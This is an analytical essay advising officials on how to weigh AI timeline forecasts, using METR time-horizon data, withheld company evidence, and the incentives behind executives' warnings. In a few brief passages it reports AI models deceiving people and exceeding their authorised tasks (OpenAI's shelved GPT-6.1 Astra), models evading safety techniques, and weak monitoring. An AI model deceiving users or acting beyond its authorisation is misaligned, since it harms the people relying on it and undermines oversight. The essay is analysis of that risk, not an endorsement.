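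Driverless cars provide more examples of failed forecasts, with firmer deadlines. In 2016 Ford promised that a car without a steering wheel or pedals would be working in a ride service by 2021, but in 2022 it closed the company developing the technology. In 2019 Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, and there were none. Waymo, Google's sister company, did open a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, but with a few hundred cars.

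These examples show that executives have been badly wrong about dates, but not how often, because people remember them for having failed.

### The record of the cautious

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters and specialists. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The typical superforecaster expected it in 2035 and the typical specialist in 2030. Earlier that year, two well-known figures in AI safety had published their own odds while arguing about how suddenly AI would improve. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on human feedback, expected smooth progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, expected jumps.

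In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

| Forecaster in 2022 | Chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Specialists in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
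| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | 0.71 at most |

All of the forecasters did far worse than if they had guessed 50 percent. A single surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3 percent chance happen about once in 43 times, but it should still change how much an official trusts each forecaster on this subject. The result was about seven times as likely on Yudkowsky's figure as on the superforecasters' (16 / 2.3), so the odds an official gives his forecast over theirs should rise by a factor of about seven.

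Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress elsewhere. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on a set of difficult school mathematics problems. They expected about 13 percent by June 2022, but the actual score was 50 percent. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI on several other tests but overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

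Sceptics' forecasts about AI have therefore been too slow, while Musk's and Ford's were too fast. The direction of the error seems to depend on the type of task. Forecasters have underestimated progress on tests with checkable answers, like Olympiad problems, and executives have overestimated progress on products that must work reliably among ordinary people, like cars. Both AGI and a dangerous AI agent involve some of each type of task.

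### Short forecasts in place of long ones

Legg's 2011 forecast will take about 17 years to resolve, which is too long for a minister to wait before spending a budget that depends on it.

A practical way to judge a speaker's forecasts within a year is to ask for ten of them about that year. Suppose an official wonders whether an executive who says "80 percent" is a good forecaster, whose events do happen 80 percent of the time, or an overconfident one, whose events happen 50 percent of the time. If the executive makes one such forecast, it is 1.6 times as likely to come true if the executive is a good forecaster (0.8 / 0.5). If the executive makes ten separate 80 percent forecasts, exactly eight coming true is about seven times as likely for the good forecaster, which is much stronger evidence.

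The questions should be about the earlier events that the long-term forecast depends on. An executive who expects AI to automate its own research by 2028 should have views on what share of experiments AI will design by next June, or how much longer a training run will take when engineers work without AI help. Questions about next quarter's revenue would instead test the executive's knowledge of the business.

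Someone can judge next year's models well and still be wrong about 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between how accurate people were on the tournament's short-range questions and how worried they were about long-run extinction risk, so a good short-range record doesn't settle the argument about that risk for either side.

### METR's time horizons

The measurement that people cite most often in arguments about timelines comes from METR, the non-profit evaluator. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff arrive at the figure. They pay skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of mostly software tasks, and take an average of the times of those who succeed. They give the same tasks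 to an AI model, usually six times each. Then they fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the task takes a person:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 percent. If *k* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80 percent reliability only on tasks of about 6.75 hours, so the choice of 50 percent matters a lot to anyone who needs reliable work. The horizon also measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI runs, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

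In March 2025 the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. They also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

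A rough calculation gives a slightly slower pace. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months is one every 4.2 months. Progress may have sped up during that period, or the new tasks may not be exactly comparable to the old ones.

#### The extrapolation to a working month

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. The horizon has to double about 2.63 times, or log₂(167 / 27), to get from 27 hours to 167. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about nine and a half months, until September 2027. METR's original estimate, from models released between 2019 and early 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it takes about 18 months, until late spring 2028.

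The starting point is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's earlier figures, taking into account that the human times are themselves estimates. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were shakier, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the new 27-hour figure could be off by as much, the range looks like this:

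| Horizon in November 2026 | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (27 / 2.3) | 14 | 27 |
| 27 hours (METR's figure) | 9.5 | 18 |
| 62 hours (27 × 2.3) | 5 | 10 |

The answer ranges from spring 2027 to early 2029, and it depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. Nobody can measure next year's doubling time yet.

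The straight-line trend assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. For AI, a 30-minute task is barely harder than a 2-minute one, so models got from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes. That supports extrapolating from 27 hours, though Fithian had few very long tasks to test it on.

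It is also unclear whether the concept still works for month-long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging task, whereas a month-long project splits naturally into parts. If a model could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of copies, some acting as managers, might then handle a project of any size. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. If it works even moderately well, the 167-hour milestone would matter less than the point, some months earlier, when teams of agents begin to handle large projects.

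#### Forecasts of the horizon itself

METR keeps publishing new measurements, so forecasters can check their predictions about them within months. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt checked one such expectation in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He thought there had been fairly good arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by that summer, but OpenAI's GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. At that year's rate of one doubling every 135 days, that was about eight months behind.

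Cotra's forecasts erred in the other direction, at least at first. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave an 80 percent chance that it would be under 40. Seven weeks later, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, already had a horizon of about 12 hours. She wrote that she had been much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026 if METR could still measure it.

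METR's November measurement of 27 hours is close to the guess she had given up on. She may have overcorrected after one surprising result, and officials could easily make the same mistake. METR had also replaced its tasks by then, so the same model might have scored higher on the old ones. Her later forecast is also hard to score because it included the condition that METR could measure the horizon.

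### What a longer horizon leaves open

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a 27-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of minutes in another job. The horizons are also based on how long tasks take a newcomer to the project. An experienced employee who knows the code would finish many of them much sooner.

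AI models perform worse when the work is messier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two strongest on Epoch AI's index of AI tests, on tasks from the research group's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Some of METR's newer tests also need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These abilities matter a lot to recursive self-improvement, which requires deciding which experiments are worth running.

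*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about how their staff use AI. Both are expressed as time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete at a given reliability. At 80 percent reliability, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

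That gap is too big to dismiss, but part of it may come from the tasks. Naam himself lists the objection that staff sometimes give AI impossible requests. If nobody could have completed 15 percent of the requests, a model would need to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall (0.80 / 0.85), so its measured horizon would be much shorter for a reason unrelated to its ability. METR uses only tasks that it believes people can do. An official who wants to know how much AI speeds up ordinary work should prefer the companies' data, but METR's data are better for judging the hardest thing a model can do.

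The choice of measure can decide whether a forecast looks good. By Naam's count, *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, assumed horizons more than 100 times as long as OpenAI's and Google's internal ones. But in November, Kokotajlo and his co-authors reported that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic as much as they had expected it to five months later. They had not said beforehand which comparison should count, so both they and Naam could choose the one that suited them.

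#### Horizons and danger

A model's time horizon does not by itself determine how dangerous it is. A model that can do a month of programming may do only what its users ask. A model with a short horizon may still be dangerous, because someone trying to make a biological weapon might need a single piece of advice that takes an expert ten minutes to give.

Reliability also matters less to attackers than to defenders. A power company can't use an agent that fails half the time, but a hacker can let it try again. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, five attempts would give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. In practice, attempts at the same task aren't independent. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model had an independent 50 percent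 chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, five attempts would still raise its overall success rate from 50 to about 66 percent. Attackers can also choose the targets on which the model does well.

So a ministry worried about attacks on the power grid should ask for tests of attacks on power grids. It can use the horizon to estimate how fast software skills are growing, and therefore how soon to repeat the tests.

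### Why progress is getting harder to measure

METR's old tasks became too easy. It warned that time horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had few tasks that long. It estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks in the set took people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of those at least some of the time, so its failures gave little evidence of where its limit was.

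The next models were harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved. But it occasionally misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task, so METR judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based that judgement partly on trends and on information from Anthropic, because the tests alone were not enough to support it.

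Paying two specialists to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Long projects also tend to have no single right answer, so people must judge the results, which is slower and invites disagreement. At the present pace, the tasks might be useful for only a few months. METR's November measurements relied on new tasks for this reason, so some of the difference between them and older figures probably comes from the tasks.

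Companies have the same problem with their own tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that report on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Officials will therefore tend to get the vaguest measurements of the most capable models, and should be more cautious about "we found no sign of it" for those models.

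### Evidence that companies withhold

Some of the most relevant evidence exists only inside the companies. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had argued in the same risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. The review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

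Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the published argument could have been too reassured.

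Reviewers in this position can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence they have and whether the public version matches the private one, but not whether the company looked in the right places. As an invented example, suppose an official starts with a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. Reviewers would spot a high risk 60 percent of the time, and would raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when the risk is low. If they report that the risk is low, the chance that it is high falls only to 10 percent (0.08 / 0.80). If they could spot a high risk 90 percent of the time, it would fall below 3 percent. A review that finds low risk should therefore reassure officials much less when the reviewers doubt their own methods.

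METR had much more access for its next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the public saw less of the evidence. Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together.

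Anthropic's public report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but an official who read only that might have imagined a speed-up of 1.3.

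In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since its previous report, so an official should ask for the old and new wording side by side. Outside review can also lead to corrections. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

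Some forecasters have already relied on evidence they can't see. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Partly because of this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows the work. Two months before the update, Kokotajlo, one of the group, told senators there was about an even chance that AI would do the whole research process by the end of 2028.

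The revision was reasonable if METR's estimate is sound, and METR is better placed to judge than anyone else outside Anthropic. But the estimate ranges from 1.3, a modest speed-up, to 3, which would mean that three years of progress now takes one. Readers can't tell which end the redacted evidence supports. A government can at least use METR's table to work out what to ask for, and Anthropic could show officials the missing items in confidence, as defence contractors do with their secrets.

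## Weigh what the speaker gains

Company forecasts often rest on evidence that an official can't see, so the official has to decide how far to trust the speaker. That depends partly on what the speaker gains if the government believes the forecast. People who call such forecasts hype have interests too, and officials should examine those in the same way.

### What a short timeline can win

The largest gain is investment. In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from the prospectus that the company had promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power and had $131 billion on hand. Investors would be unlikely to back such large commitments for a product that was twenty years away. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, so it was already preparing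 to sell shares when Amodei issued his September warning.

Money can also depend on the definition of AGI. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Under the terms at the time, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's newer technology once OpenAI reached AGI, so the two companies had opposite interests in when to announce it.

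A government that expects decisive AI within two years has a reason to sign contracts now and to keep advanced chips from its rivals, and both policies can benefit AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Chinese developers compete with Anthropic for customers, so the controls would help his company even if the security argument for them were sound.

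Rules can suit large firms because much of the cost of obeying them is fixed. Suppose outside testing costs a developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, and 40 percent for a start-up with sales of $50 million.

A reputation for caution also attracts staff, as Amodei says openly. He wrote that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, so that competitors will copy the practice. It's a good argument, but Anthropic still gains recruits from its caution.

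### What it can cost

Warnings have made their speakers unpopular in Washington. Curi (2026) found in *Washington's message to AI execs* that even officials who favour AI wished the executives would talk less. Republican Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary". The Federal Trade Commission is developing an investigation that covers Anthropic and OpenAI, and a recent poll found that most Americans think AI is bad for society. A company that persuades legislators of the danger may also get stricter rules than it asked for and have to delay its models.

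Some of these losses would be smaller than they look. If every developer has to slow down, the leader keeps its lead. Executives may also have faced a harsher alternative, since Senator Sanders was already pressing for a pause. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others.

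### What the doubters stand to gain

Chip sellers have an unusual mix of interests. Excitement about AI makes customers buy more chips, but fear of it can lead to export controls and slower training, which would both reduce sales. Jensen Huang has said that AGI has arrived and that the fears are overblown. Both statements suit a company that sells chips, and both could still be his honest opinion.

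David Sacks, the most prominent critic of the warnings, is a venture capitalist who helps lead the president's council of science advisers. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Venture capitalists fund start-ups, which would be less able than the leading laboratories to afford an approval process. Government officials also have a stake. AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese" (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026).

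Academics and campaigners usually have less money at stake, but they compete for attention and grants. A group that works on surveillance or working conditions will find it easier to get a hearing if legislators stop talking about extinction. Researchers who built their careers on methods other than large language models would look wiser if those models stalled. Most doubters risk less by being wrong than a company does, since professors don't get sued for underestimating AI.

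### How far a statement should move a listener

A likelihood ratio turns these suspicions into a number. It is the chance that a speaker would make a statement if the claim were true, divided by the chance that the speaker would make it if the claim were false. An official multiplies the odds they gave the claim beforehand by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if true / chance of the statement if false)

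Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI able to cause a catastrophe will exist within three years, which is odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. A chief executive then announces that the danger is near. The official thinks the executive would be 90 percent likely to say this if it were true and 60 percent likely even if it were false, because the warning attracts investors and staff. Multiplying the odds by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, gives new odds of 0.375, a probability of about 27 percent.

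The official's estimate rises by only seven points, even though nearly every honest executive would have given the warning. If the executive's interests made the warning just as likely either way, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 20 percent.

The same calculation applies to doubters. Suppose an investor would call the fears a panic 90 percent of the time if the danger were distant and 70 percent of the time if it were near. The ratio in favor of a near danger is 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, so the investor's statement lowers the official's estimate from 20 percent to about 16 percent.

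A second warning from the same company adds almost no evidence, because an executive who has given one warning will repeat it whatever happens. If the official multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each of ten speeches by the same executive, the estimate would rise from 20 percent to more than 90.

### Acts that cost something

A costly signal is an act that supports a claim and would be harder for someone who did not believe it. The economist Michael Spence explained the logic in 1973 using the example of job applicants. An employer can learn something about applicants' ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find the degree easier to earn. The strength of the signal depends on how much harder the act is for a pretender than for a believer.

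Suppose an insider does something that the official thinks is 30 percent likely if the danger is near and 5 percent likely if it isn't. The action is six times as likely if the danger is near, so the official's odds that it is near rise from 0.25 to 1.5, which raises the probability from 20 percent to 60 percent.

These figures generously assume that insiders' beliefs closely track the danger. A sacrifice directly shows only that the person is sincere, so it can't be better evidence of danger than the sincere belief behind it. If a third of insiders who believe in the danger would make the sacrifice, and nobody else would, then getting 30 and 5 percent requires 90 percent of insiders to believe in the danger when it is near and only 15 percent when it isn't. But insiders who share an office and read the same papers might believe in it 60 percent of the time when it isn't near. The sacrifice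 would then be 30 percent likely when the danger is near and 20 percent likely when it isn't, so the ratio is 1.5 again and the official is back at 27 percent.

#### Coxon's shares

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, as Mills reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety before him, but they had worked for years and presumably owned their shares by then.

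Coxon gave up only four months' worth of shares, and he still owns some in OpenAI, which could gain from excitement about AI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he was afraid, but much weaker evidence of anything he saw.

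Officials also heard of Coxon only because he resigned. Suppose the leading laboratories employ 3,000 researchers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in public protest in a given year if the danger is distant, or 3 in 1,000 if it is near. At least one will resign in 95 percent of years in the first case and in nearly every year in the second. The likelihood ratio for a single report that somebody resigned is therefore about 1.05, which would raise the official's probability that the danger is near from 20 percent to 21. The number of resignations is more useful, since the official should expect about three a year if the danger is distant and nine if it is near.

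According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less than Coxon did, but a company would be unlikely to choose that message as marketing a few weeks before a share sale.

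#### OpenAI's unreleased model

On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

The decision cost OpenAI sales, although a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. But a company that dismissed the risk of catastrophe might have done the same, since businesses don't want to pay for an agent that deceives them. If the decision was 40 percent likely with the danger near and 20 percent likely otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 2, which raises the official's estimate from 20 percent to 33 percent. The test results would be better evidence than OpenAI's behaviour, so a government should ask to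 see them.

Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing the sale looks expensive, but companies do so for many reasons, including nervous investors.

#### Anthropic's fourteen days

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that the law should stop companies from using a much more capable new model to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after they build it. Anthropic would start with 14 days on its own, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the offer. He calculated that if the point of no return is six model generations away, the waiting would give humanity 84 more days.

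Even that is generous, as Häggström acknowledged, because it assumes no progress during the wait. Anthropic's staff would still have the previous model. Suppose that model lets them work at 1.8 times their unaided speed and the new one at 2 times. They would then work a tenth slower for 14 days, losing 1.4 days of progress per model, or about 8 days over six generations. The loss would be greater if the new model were a bigger improvement.

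A promise this easy to make is weak evidence. If it was 50 percent likely with the danger near and 40 percent likely otherwise, it should raise the official's estimate that the danger is near from 20 percent to only 24. Anthropic's refusal to wait 60 to 90 days on its own may be stronger evidence. If each new model speeds up research by a tenth, a 90-day wait would set the company back only nine days per model, which it could accept if it had a comfortable lead. Either Anthropic thinks its lead is very small, or it expects each new model to speed up research by much more than that. The second explanation would support Amodei's claim that self-improvement is close.

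#### The share sale

On 19 November, the same month as the essay, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported. A company would want money for computing power and safety research whether or not it expected powerful AI soon. Anthropic sold only about 5 percent of itself, which suits founders who think the rest will be worth more later but is also quite ordinary. The sale is therefore about equally likely either way, though critics see a contradiction in selling shares in a company whose product might kill the buyers. It gives an official a reason to discount the warnings that came before it, but no reason to think them false.

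#### Acts that support a different claim

Anthropic's most expensive stand had little to do with AI timelines. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company refused to allow every lawful government use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then named Anthropic a supply chain risk and that the two sides are still in court. Losing government business is strong evidence that Anthropic means what it says about those uses, but it is hardly evidence that powerful AI will arrive in 2027.

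Other actions count against the company. Anthropic has asked governments to test new models, but the *Financial Times* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a government spokesperson who said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. Amodei also attended Trump's meeting with AI executives in late September without disclosing that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on 8 October. One official accused Anthropic of "hiding the ball", while the company said it had briefed the agencies once its reviews were complete.

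### What companies tell investors

Executives have more reason to choose their words carefully in a prospectus than in a speech. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue a company over a seriously misleading statement or omission in its filing, usually without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors, the officers who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares. Lying to Congress can be a crime, but a prosecutor would have to prove the witness knew the statement was false, which is almost impossible with a forecast. A speech to the Security Council carries even less legal risk.

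A website called The State of AI argued in September that for five years Anthropic had lost little by discussing existential risk, because doing so set it apart from competitors, but that writing the risk into a signed filing would be a different matter. Anthropic did include it in the filing, warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledging that people inside the company shared this concern. It also said that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

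The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to a count in Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). But Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company whose machines aren't generally expected to cause a catastrophe, had a risk section of 50,400 words.

Investors sue companies far more often for leaving out dangers than for exaggerating them, so lawyers add every risk they can think of. After Anthropic's years of public warnings, leaving extinction out would have been riskier than including it. If a sincere company was 95 percent likely to include the passage and an insincere one 85 percent, the passage raises the official's estimate that the company is sincere from 20 percent to only 22.

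An official can learn more from the differences between the filing and the speeches. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) set some of the filing's passages beside Amodei's September warning, and Mowshowitz read the filing closely for its statements about safety.

| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic to investors |
|---|---|---|
| **Human extinction** | A 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity | A risk that advanced AI could pose, with no percentage in the passages that Ortutay and Nolan quote |
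| **Timing** | AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | AI could outrun the company's ability to make it safe, with no date in those passages |
| **Recursive self-improvement** | Dangerous for any company in its full form | The core of the business plan, in Mowshowitz's reading |
| **Slowing down** | Companies and democratic governments should do it together | Anthropic won't do it alone, in Mowshowitz's reading |

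Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal business. That fits the first two rows, though investors could read Amodei's essays. The last row shows no conflict, since Amodei has said in public that most of the slowdown must be collective.

A legislator should ask Anthropic about the third row. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants the law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. The two positions are compatible if the business plan stops short of that point. The legislator should ask how far the plan goes and whether Anthropic would put the answer in a filing.

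In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) pointed out that the filing contains little about AI's risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus addressed to the public. That prospectus would carry more weight if someone could sue over its omissions.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it can keep new competitors out.

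Sacks made the charge on the day Amodei published his September essay. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or else an election-season trick, as Berkowitz reported. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) gives his fuller argument. He said the frontier companies didn't need an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel", because they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He also opposed giving them an approval process that replaced product liability, the law that lets people sue over harmful products, and questioned whether METR was independent.

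*Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) reports similar suspicions among some Republicans in Congress. Representative Brad Knott distrusted big businesses that use big government "to suppress competition". Representative Troy Downing said that anyone predicting doom could stop the work in their own company, "so there's something else going on there". When an interviewer told Bessent that executives were asking for regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down."

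Some of the evidence fits the charge. In October Anthropic proposed a safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, which the company had broadly opposed. It later retreated from parts of the bill. Large firms commonly ask for one national rule in place of many state ones. Anthropic says it opposes overriding state laws unless strict federal rules replace them.

But Sacks's test can't separate a sincere company from a cynical one. A chief executive who truly feared AI might still refuse to stop alone, because less careful rivals would carry on. Suppose that one company in ten would stop if the danger were near, and none would otherwise. Seeing a company carry on then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which lowers the official's 20 percent only to about 18. Häggström thinks this excuse is morally worthless, and that anyone on course to destroy the world should do whatever delays it, regardless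 of what others do. He may be right about what the companies ought to do, but that doesn't show their fear is insincere. The companies also did some of what Sacks asked. Anthropic let in outside evaluators, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models soon after his post, though an incident with a research model prompted the pause.

Product liability is a weaker alternative than Sacks suggests. It works well for harms that a company can pay for, and from 9 December the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software, so an injured person won't have to prove negligence. But a company can't pay out more than it owns. Anthropic itself says the insurance industry might not be able to cover the rest, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to deter the largest disasters.

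An official can check a proposed rule for regulatory capture without deciding whether its sponsor is sincere. A testing requirement that applies only above a high threshold of computing power binds the companies asking for it and spares most start-ups. An exemption from competition law that covers safety tests is much less suspicious than one that also covers prices and release dates.

#### The analysts and AI Now

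ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites experts, analysts and former government evaluators who suspected the companies of seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules when they needed capital and an election was near. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers, such as military AI systems that already kill people. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

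Anthropic's reply is partly fair. Amodei asked the Senate for mandatory testing in July 2023, more than three years before the share sale, so the company didn't invent the request for the sale. But it was also raising money from private investors in 2023. Shoker's point still holds despite both replies, because a warning about the future can be true and still draw attention away from true warnings about the present.

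The AI Now Institute argued more broadly in 2025 that the promise of AGI has a "market-boosting function", since it keeps money flowing into the large-scale computing that a few companies already dominate. It also argued that warnings of extinction have much the same effect, because they make flawed systems look all-powerful and feed an arms race with China, which has led to ever stricter export controls.

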